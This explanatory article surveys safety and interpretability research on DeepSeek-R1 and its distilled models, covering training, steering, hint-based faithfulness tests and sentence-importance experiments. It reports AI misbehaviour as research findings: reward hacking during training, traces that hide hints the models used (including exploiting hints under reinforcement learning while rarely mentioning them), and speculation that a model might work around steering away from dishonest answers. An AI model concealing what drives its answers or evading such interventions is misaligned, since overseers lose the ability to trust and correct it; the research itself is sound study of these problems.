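# Safety research that stayed with DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

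## What DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models are

DeepSeek-R1, or R1, is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working in ordinary language before giving an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and it can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, so anyone can download, run, inspect and alter R1. DeepSeek also released six smaller models alongside R1, called the R1 distills, which it had trained on reasoning traces from the R1 project.

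AI safety researchers have studied both R1 and its distilled models. Some asked which sentences in a reasoning trace determine the final answer. Others looked inside the distilled models for what makes them change course or express doubt, tried to get R1 to help with harmful tasks, or mapped which topics in Chinese politics it refuses to discuss. Newer open models have since appeared, and some researchers have moved to them while others still use R1 and its distilled models. Whether they have good reasons for staying with the older models depends largely on what those models are and how DeepSeek made them.

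### How DeepSeek trained R1

An ordinary language model will also write out intermediate steps if a user asks for them. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), the difference is that an ordinary model tends to follow one approach to the end, even when it is wrong, while a reasoning model tries several, rechecks them, and then sums up the best one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical paper, describes how the company built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base. That model dates from December 2024 and was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it routes each token through a small selection of its parts.

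DeepSeek first ran an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied reinforcement learning directly to this base model, with no worked examples to imitate. The model generated 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program graded the attempts, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against test cases. It also gave some credit for putting the reasoning between the required tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself.

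The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns one point, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero, so the update makes none of them more or less probable.

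Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. Researchers later used such words as markers of backtracking, where a model abandons or rechecks its line of reasoning.

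R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 proper, DeepSeek therefore put the base model through four stages, alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of R1-Zero traces that ended in correct answers, had human annotators and its chat model DeepSeek-V3 rework them into a readable first-person style, and fine-tuned the base model on the result.
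2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems as before, with an added reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. It sampled new traces from the stage 2 model and kept the correct, readable ones, about 600,000 in all. To these it added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and the like. It then fine-tuned on the whole set, and, as Marjanović and colleagues point out, it began again from DeepSeek-V3-Base for this and did not continue from the stage 2 model.
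4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with general requests. For the general requests, separate reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek had trained the harmlessness scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

The reinforcement learning in Stage 4 lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness scores only in the last 400. Longer training on learned scores led to reward hacking, in which the score goes up while the model gets no better or even gets worse. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness score only to the final answer, but applied the harmlessness score to the entire response, including the reasoning trace.

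The traces sound conversational partly because DeepSeek chose to have them written in the first person, which users find more engaging. DeepSeek warns in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper that the vivid patterns mainly reflect its engineering and are not a sign of human-like intelligence. This is a reason not to take "Hmm, wait, let me check that" as a direct view of the computation.

### The six distills

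DeepSeek used a much simpler method to make the distills. It fine-tuned existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, each for two to three passes over the 800,000 samples from stage 3.

| R1 distill | Model it started from | AIME 2024, % correct | Original licence of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | Apache 2.0 |
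| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | Llama 3.1 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | Llama 3.3 |

(The number in each name is the parameter count in billions. R1 itself scored 79.8% on the same test.)

DeepSeek gave the distills no reinforcement learning of their own and left that work to others, although it expected such a stage to improve them substantially. The distills were made by SFT distillation only, which means supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model on a larger model's traces. This training pushed them towards producing text like R1's, but never rewarded them for reaching a right answer. They also never went through stage 4. Many of the 2025 findings about "reasoning models" are about these distills, and how far they carry over to models that went through reinforcement learning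 is a separate empirical question.

Training smaller models to imitate R1 worked very well for getting good scores. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning alone, as it had R1-Zero, and that model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

DeepSeek describes the 800,000 samples used to train the distills as R1's output, but according to the paper's appendix, the reasoning samples come from the stage 2 checkpoint and part of the remainder comes from DeepSeek-V3's old training data. If that account is exact, the finished R1 wrote none of the distills' training data, and the safety training in stage 4 could not have affected them even indirectly. The 70B distill also differs slightly from the other five because Meta had already tuned its starting model to follow instructions, which could matter for any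 test of refusals.

### What researchers gained in January 2025

The leading reasoning model before R1 was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison quoted the company's reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. He was unhappy with the decision because developers could not see how the model had reached its answer. OpenAI also kept the training recipe private. Google later made Gemini 2.5's traces accessible, as Marjanović and colleagues note, but not its weights or training recipe. The 2026 post *What Is Reasoning* still describes hidden traces as the norm, with open-weight models as the exception.

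R1 came with full traces, weights and a permissive licence all at once. In its release note DeepSeek (2025) put code and models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification, and it expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs. (For the distills, the licences of the Qwen and Llama originals still matter.)

A readable trace lets a researcher count and classify what is in it. With the weights, the researcher also has full control over the text the model continues from, and so can cut a trace in the middle, change one sentence and let the model continue from there. They can also record the numbers inside the network while it runs, or change them and see how the output changes. A downloaded copy runs without the filtering that DeepSeek applies to its own service, so its refusals and evasions come from the weights.

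The models' size affected who could study them and how. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up roughly 670 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics processor (GPU) holds. PaddleNLP's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B Files* lists the smallest distill's weights as a single 3.3-gigabyte file, which fits on one consumer card. The example command in DeepSeek's model card splits the 32B distill over two GPUs. A doctoral student could work with these distills, which helps explain why studies of internal mechanisms mostly used them. Tests of behaviour could use R1 itself through a paid service.

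Each distill also has a counterpart that never went through the distillation, and comparing the two helps isolate what the reasoning data added. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran five distills and five ordinary Qwen and Llama models on the same 100 tasks. The distills' responses averaged 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and more of their sentences expressed uncertainty or changed course. Most of the ordinary models were instruction-tuned versions rather than the exact checkpoints that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, so some of the difference may come from Alibaba's and Meta's own tuning.

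DeepSeek did not release the training data, so nobody outside the company can look up which examples produced a given behaviour in R1. This limits every outside attempt to explain where such behaviour comes from.

### Activations, sampling and KL divergence

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, from a few dozen to around eighty. Each token enters as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors for the tokens so far and adds it to the current token's vector. The running total that passes up the stack is called the residual stream, and its values for a particular token at a particular layer are called activations. Venhoff and colleagues use "activations" in this sense, for the output of each layer. Because every layer adds to the same stream, a researcher can also add a chosen vector at one layer during generation, and its effect carries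 through to all the layers above. The added vector is called a steering vector when it strengthens or weakens some behaviour.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the draw more random. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1 and about 84% at temperature 0.6. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token. DeepSeek recommends 0.6 for R1 and the distilled models, since values outside 0.5 to 0.7 risk endless repetition or incoherent text.

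A trace is therefore only one of many that the model could have produced. Asking the same question twice can produce different arguments and different answers. On AIME 2024, R1 was right 79.8% of the time on a single try, but at least one of 64 tries was right for 90.0% of the problems. A careful study of a trace therefore examines many rollouts, which are sampled continuations that run to a final answer, and measures how the answers are distributed.

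Comparing two such distributions calls for a measure of how far apart they are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution Q and an old one P it is

D_KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x) / P(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose that 90 of 100 rollouts from some point in a trace end in answer A and 10 in answer B. A researcher removes one sentence, samples again, and gets 50 and 50. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is

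0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats.

If the removal had changed nothing, the KL divergence would be 0. It has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the new distribution includes an answer that had zero probability in the old one, so researchers have to smooth the counts when samples are small. The KL divergence also depends on direction, even though people call it a distance, so two studies that compute it in opposite directions are reporting different quantities. For example, going from 50/50 to 90/10 gives about 0.37 nats, while going from 90/10 to 50/50 gives about 0.51.

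The measure applies to any pair of probability distributions. Venhoff and colleagues apply it to the model's next-token probabilities to find the layer where an intervention matters most. DeepSeek used it in training R1 as a small penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

### Why a question can stay tied to one model

Some questions can only be answered by studying R1 itself, such as what it refuses to discuss about Chinese politics or how readily it helps with dangerous requests. Audits of newer models don't replace the results for R1, which stay useful for as long as people run its weights or build on them.

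Other work stays with a model because of the data and tools already built for it. Venhoff and colleagues built their code and datasets on the distills and published them, including the layer they chose for each behaviour in each model. A team that starts from this material can begin its own experiment at once. Its research question may apply to other models too, but to switch, the team would have to generate and label new traces and find the right layers again.

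Sometimes nobody has repeated an R1 experiment on another model. Marjanović and colleagues studied R1 across a wide range of topics, from the length of its traces to its handling of moral questions in different languages. When Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss came out, they reran some of the mathematical part. For all three models, each problem has a range of trace lengths that works best, and accuracy falls beyond it. Qwen3 also reasoned much as R1 did, but gpt-oss followed a very different pattern. They did not rerun the safety, cultural and language-processing experiments, so the study leaves open whether those results describe reasoning models in general or only R1.

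## Whether R1 was the only open frontier-scale reasoning model of 2025

For about three months after R1's release, researchers had no comparable open model to move to, which may be one reason they stayed with it. Other companies released large open reasoning models from April 2025 onwards, and by August several were about as capable as R1. R1 remained unusually large for longer, but its size also made it harder to study.

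### The open reasoning models released in 2025

| Model | Developer | Released in 2025 | Total parameters (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January | 671 | 37 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Ultra | NVIDIA | April | 253 | 253 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 29 April | 235 | 22 |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 28 May | 671 | 37 |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | June | 456 | 46 |
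| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | by 3 August | 355 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August | 117 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November | about 1,000 | 32 |
| OLMo 3 Think (larger version) | Ai2 | November | 32 | 32 |

The dates for Qwen3-235B-A22B, R1-0528 and GLM-4.5 come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. The gpt-oss-120b figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The other rows are based on the developers' announcements. The table leaves out some later updates, such as Alibaba's July revision of Qwen3.

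R1-0528 is DeepSeek's May update of R1. It has the same architecture but different weights, and some papers that refer to "DeepSeek-R1" actually used it.

### What "frontier-scale" could mean

If "frontier-scale" refers to total parameters, DeepSeek was the only developer with an open reasoning model of that size until November at the latest, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. (The original Kimi K2, from July, is just as big, but Moonshot had not trained it to produce long reasoning traces.) *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely people use open models, puts everything above 250 billion parameters in one size class. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion, just qualifies, so by that standard R1 was the only such model until April. Counting the parameters used per token also gives April, because Llama-Nemotron-Ultra uses all of its parameters for every token,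 nearly seven times as many as R1 uses.

R1 was never at the frontier in training computation, another measure of scale. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for R1-0528 and 3.5 × 10²⁶, almost ninety times as many, for Grok 3, a closed model that xAI announced in February 2025. Its estimates for Qwen3-235B-A22B and GLM-4.5 are slightly higher than for R1-0528.

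Most people who call R1 a frontier model probably mean that it performed like one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1-0528 scores 139.6 on it, four points above the April version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, its main open rival that spring, and a point below the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.1 in June 2025, so R1-0528 was about level with the closed frontier of six months earlier.

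By August DeepSeek had lost most of that lead over other open models. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where R1 scored 79.8%, OpenAI reports 95.8% for gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting and without tools. Mathematics is a strength of the gpt-oss models, so this overstates the general difference. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave both models the same 498 exam questions and found nearly equal accuracy, 86.9% for R1 and 85.0% for gpt-oss-120b.

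The post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives a similar chronology based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but one that never caught up with the closed ones. R1-0528 came closer to o1 but did not match it. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then only roughly caught up with DeepSeek, so eleven months after o1, no open model had matched it on these tasks.

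R1 looks most exceptional when judged by the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds that this gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025. Its later estimate is that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI's index gives a smaller average gap of three months, and Epoch AI puts the gap since January 2026 at four months. The size of the gap depends on the tests, and open models may score better on public questions if their developers trained on them. None of these estimates puts R1 level with the best closed models, so "near-frontier" describes it better than "frontier-scale".

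### The cost of working with all 671 billion parameters

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses different parameters for different tokens. All 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, even though the model uses only 37 billion for each token. The weights take up roughly 670 gigabytes and need nine 80-gigabyte GPUs, one more than a typical server holds. gpt-oss-120b needs only one such GPU because OpenAI compressed most of its weights to 4.25 bits each.

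Recording R1's internal activations also takes storage. R1 has 61 layers and represents each token by 7,168 numbers at every layer. At two bytes per number, a full record takes up about 0.87 megabytes per token, or more than 4 gigabytes for a 5,000-token trace. The same trace in gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers and 2,880 numbers per layer, would need about one gigabyte.

Sampling many continuations also takes a lot of compute. Analysing one trace with 100 rollouts from each of 100 sentences requires 10,000 continuations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) remark in *Reasoning Theater* that even simple behaviours can take too much compute to analyse this way in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

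Because of these costs, much of the research described as being about R1 actually studies its distilled models. For example, Venhoff and colleagues set out to characterise the thinking mechanisms of DeepSeek-R1 but ran their analysis on distilled models. They disclose this, but a reader who sees only the stated aim could easily take the findings to be about R1.

Some groups did use the full model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on near-frontier models. One of their two examples is a project by the interpretability company Goodfire.

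### Goodfire's sparse autoencoders

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two sparse autoencoders that the company trained on the full R1 in 2025. Goodfire believed they were the first public ones for a true reasoning model, or for any model of this size.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that breaks an activation vector down into simpler parts. Individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them and reuses each number for many concepts. The autoencoder therefore learns a large set of directions, called features, and tries to rebuild every vector from just a few of them. In the standard version, it takes an activation vector x and computes

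f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The matrices W and the offsets b are what the autoencoder learns, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so most strengths end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and work out what it seems to represent.

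Goodfire trained two autoencoders on R1's activations, one using its own general reasoning dataset and the other using a public collection of mathematical reasoning. Some of the features matched behaviours typical of reasoning models, including backtracking. Goodfire released both autoencoders, along with databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly, which researchers can search even if they can't run R1.

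A feature's direction can also serve as a steering vector. When Goodfire steered R1 this way, it found two effects it had not seen in ordinary models.

The first concerned timing. Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of the response, but with R1 this worked only after the model had produced an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suspects that such openings were so common in the training data that R1 processes them almost as part of the prompt. It also found tokens with abnormally high activations near the end of the opening, while in other models these usually appear at the very start of the response.

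The second effect appeared when Goodfire turned a feature up too far. An ordinary model becomes fixated on the concept and then incoherent. With some features, R1 first went back to its normal behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. This happened, for example, with a feature for answering quickly when R1 was asked what the meaning of life is. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects it, as it does when an approach to a hard problem fails. If so, steering a reasoning model away from dishonest answers could be harder than it looks, since the model might work around the intervention.

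That would matter a lot for safety, but there is little evidence for it. Goodfire showed individual examples, had not yet checked systematically how often either effect occurs, and reported no tests on the distilled models. Knowing about the first effect is useful for anyone who wants to steer R1. The second still needs a proper experiment, preferably on several reasoning models.

### Whether R1's traces mention the hints it uses

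Other studies needed only R1's traces, which researchers could get through a paid service. These studies test faithfulness, meaning whether a trace shows what led to the answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint's influence.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test within weeks of R1's release. They used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and added hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. Another language model judged whether each trace indicated that the professor's opinion changed the answer. Repeating the opinion was not enough. R1's traces met this standard in 59% of the switched cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3,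 the company's ordinary chat model.

A distill could not have replaced R1 in this comparison, because Chua and Evans were interested in the effect of reinforcement learning. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so the difference between them comes from later training. Chua and Evans suggest that rewarding correct answers does not discourage a model from mentioning awkward influences, while the learned scores used for chat models may. When they asked GPT-4o to act as such a scoring model, it preferred responses that left out the hint. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the real scoring models.

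R1's traces acknowledged other hints much less often, at rates of 34% for a long argument for one option and 25% for a black square next to the supposedly correct option. When the user asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, the rate was near zero for every model.

Anthropic researchers later ran a similar test on R1 and their own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary of their results, R1 disclosed the hints it had used 39% of the time and Claude 25%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace was not a sign of fuller disclosure. In another experiment, the team found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, the traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

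Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. The hints included the professor, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. This time R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%.

The three studies put R1's disclosure rate at 59%, 39% and 74.8%. Young gives three likely reasons for the gap between his figure and Anthropic's. His hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the paid service may have been running an updated R1. His own data support the last reason, since the R1 he tested scored 81.5% on GPQA Diamond, ten points above what DeepSeek reported for the January model. The rate also depends on the choice of judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases before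 consulting other language models, gave 94.8% on the same responses. A disclosure rate therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of R1.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. R1 ranked fifth among Young's 12 models. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, had the highest rate, 89.9%, while gpt-oss-120b reached 84.9% and the lowest rate was 39.7%. The number of parameters used per token explained almost none of the variation. R1 also had the second-highest rate of switching to the suggested answer, at 41.2% of hinted runs.

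Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. It found mentions of the hint in 95.5% of R1's traces and 72.5% of its answers. For gpt-oss-120b, it found them in 93.0% of traces and none of the answers. This is a good argument for having access to the traces, since gpt-oss-120b's answers alone would not have revealed the hints.

### Decoding R1's answer before the trace ends

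Hint tests treat the model as a black box. Boppana and colleagues instead examined model internals to find out whether a model has already settled on an answer while its trace still reads as if it were deliberating, which they call performative reasoning. Their main models were gpt-oss-120b and one they call "DeepSeek-R1 671B" in the abstract but specify as R1-0528 in the methods section. They added the four Qwen-based distills to compare model sizes. *Thought Branches*, a resampling study, also used R1-0528.

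They tried to predict the final answer from the first part of a trace in three ways:

- They trained an attention probe, a small classifier that reads the activations so far, learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and outputs a probability for each of the four options.
- They cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it already indicated an answer.

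If the probe succeeds long before the outside reader does, the activations contain an answer that the text does not yet show. A simpler probe that used a single token did barely better than chance.

On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, well ahead of the outside reader. On GPQA Diamond, all methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast accuracy rose for the probe and for the reader, where a difference near zero means that the two improve together. For R1-0528, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's reasoning looked partly performative even on hard questions. If they had tested only R1-0528, they might have concluded that performative reasoning practically disappears on hard questions.

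Boppana and colleagues then asked whether "wait" moments are also performative. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1-0528, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The researchers conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. That seems plausible, although a harder question could lower the probe's confidence and prompt more rechecking without one causing the other. The link was much weaker when they looked at timing. On MMLU, R1-0528's reconsiderations were twice as common soon after a jump in the probe's confidence, but this didn't hold on GPQA Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b reconsiderations tended to come before the jump.

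The probe could also save computation. Stopping R1-0528 on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and preserved 97% of the model's accuracy.

Using the full model mattered because a study of the distills alone would have found much less performative reasoning. On MMLU, the probe could read the answer early in R1-0528's traces. In the 7B to 32B distills, its accuracy stayed flat until late in the trace, and in the 1.5B distill it started near chance. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since a larger model can recall more answers without working them out. But R1-0528 also went through reinforcement learning, which the distills did not, so their comparison can't show whether size or training explains the difference.

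### What download figures can show

Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, up to March 2026. By then, Alibaba's Qwen family had been downloaded 942 million times and Meta's Llama family 476 million times, with DeepSeek far behind. Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models. Across all developers, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of downloads.

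DeepSeek did far better among large models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, with data up to December 2025, reports that two versions each of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 surpassed every large Qwen model. But OpenAI was catching up. By the end of 2025, its two gpt-oss models together had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b alone.

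These counts are a poor guide to what researchers use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch a small model inflate its total. A company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. A researcher who queries R1 through a paid service, as Young did, adds nothing to the count. OpenRouter, the service he used, instead measures how much text open models process for its users. DeepSeek's share among the leading open models was 31.1% in January 2026, but this covers all its models and every kind of customer.

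Neither Lambert and Brand nor Interconnects counted which models appear in research papers, but the 2026 studies in this section show two ways R1 stayed in use after alternatives arrived. Boppana and colleagues paired R1's May update with gpt-oss-120b, which let them see where the two differ. Young included R1 as a "replication baseline" because Anthropic had already tested it and he could check his results against Anthropic's.

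## Experiments on which sentences in a reasoning trace matter

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues tried to identify which sentences in a trace lead R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the distills, to its answer, whereas Boppana and colleagues asked how early in a trace a model has settled on its answer. They call a sentence a "thought anchor" if it has an outsized influence on the final answer and on the rest of the trace. They found that sentences that set out a plan or express doubt tend to have more influence than those that do the calculating. In the June 2025 version of the paper, this finding is based on 20 traces from ten mathematics problems.

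Interpretability research usually examines how a network produces a single token. In *Thought Anchors*, a post that summarises the paper of the same title, Bogdan and Macar explain that this doesn't carry over well to reasoning models, because a trace is thousands of tokens long and the model builds on tokens it sampled at random. They therefore treat sentences as the intermediate steps of the computation, since a single token rarely holds a complete step and a paragraph often holds several.

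### The traces and a worked example

Bogdan and colleagues used problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. They ran the distill ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each of the ten, they generated one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. No single sentence can change the answer much on a problem that the model always solves, so the results describe problems that it solves only some of the time. The analysis also leaves out the last part of each trace, after the point where more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer.

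GPT-4o then sorted the sentences into eight categories, which Bogdan and colleagues adapted from Venhoff and colleagues:

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle" |
| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | "Let me compute each term" |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, a formula or a detail of the problem | 2¹⁸ = 262,144 |
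| Active computation | Calculates | 393,216 + 24,576 = 417,792 |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
| Result consolidation | Draws results together | "That's five digits in total" |
| Self-checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Wait, let me check my calculations again" |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

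Calculation was the most common category, with 32.7% of all sentences, followed by fact retrieval (20.1%), planning (15.5%) and uncertainty (14.0%).

Most of these examples come from the trace that Bogdan and colleagues analyse most closely. The question was how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits suggest 20 bits. But 6 in binary is 110, and it only becomes 0110 when someone pads it to four places. Nobody writes the leading zero of a number, so the right answer is 19. The model got there by a detour:

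| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | There are five digits of four bits each, which makes 20 bits. |
| 12 | It should make sure, because a leading zero might affect the count. |
| 13–33 | It could convert the number to decimal. The sum 6×16⁴ + 6×16³ + 6×16² + 6×16 + 6 comes to 419,430. |
| 34–41 | That number lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it has 19 bits. |
| 42–63 | This doesn't agree with the earlier 20. It repeats both calculations and gets 19 again. |
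| 64–73 | It looks for the reason, suggests leading zeros in sentence 66, and then goes back and forth between 19 and 20. |

From that point on, every rollout ended in the right answer.

The transcript also shows that GPT-4o's labels are rough. Sentence 66 is a possible explanation for the disagreement, leading zeros, and sentence 72 is another version of the same idea. GPT-4o labelled both as plan generation, although neither contains a plan. This matters because the main finding is partly about plans. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's last-layer activations, and it reached a macro-F1 score (accuracy averaged across the categories) of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The categories therefore correspond to some real difference inside the model, but the classifier learned from GPT-4o's labels, so its success can't show that those labels were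 right.

### Two measures of a sentence's effect on the answer

The simpler measure, forced-answer importance, uses forced answers, as Boppana and colleagues did. After each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's score is the KL divergence between the distributions of the model's answers just before and just after it. Calculations score highest on this measure.

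*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this test to newer models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and finds that accuracy and commitment to an answer both rise as the model receives more of its trace.

Forcing an answer gives the model no chance to finish its work. Suppose a problem needs a calculation that the model always does late in the trace. Forced answers will be wrong at every point before that calculation, even right after the sentence where the model decided on the method, so all the credit goes to the calculation and none to the decision.

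Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model carry on to the end. They compute what they call counterfactual importance in four steps:

1. They sample 100 rollouts that start just after the sentence Sᵢ, so that the trace keeps it. The final answers of these rollouts are A.
2. They sample 100 rollouts that start just before Sᵢ, so that the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place and continues from there. The final answers are A′.
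3. They discard the rollouts from step 2 in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ.
4. They compute the KL divergence between the remaining answers and those from step 1.

As a formula, this is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where ≉ stands for "differs in meaning from". To judge this, a small embedding model turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. Two sentences count as different if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is below 0.8. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so the filter keeps about half of the rollouts overall.

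Without the filter, the score would be lower, because the model often replaces a sentence with one that expresses the same idea, and those rollouts don't show what would happen without that idea. Suppose that 90% of rollouts that keep a sentence end in the answer 19 and the rest in 20. When the model has to write a new sentence, it repeats the idea in 40 of 100 cases, and 90% of those rollouts also end in 19. In the other 60 cases it writes something different, and only 30% of those rollouts end in 19. Without the filter, 54% of all the resampled answers are 19, and the divergence is about 0.43 nats. With the filter, the divergence is about 1.03 nats.

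By counterfactual importance, planning and uncertainty sentences rank above calculation and fact retrieval, which reverses the order that forced answers suggest.

Sentence 41 of the hexadecimal trace, which works out that the number has 19 bits, helps explain how both can be right. If the model is forced to answer just before this sentence, its trace contains an explicit 20 but no explicit 19. Just after it, the model can copy the 19, so one would expect the forced answers to shift a lot. But if someone deletes the sentence and lets the model continue, the preceding lines already place 419,430 between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the model will very likely do the calculation that the answer depends on in its next sentence. It was less certain that the model would convert the number to decimal at all.

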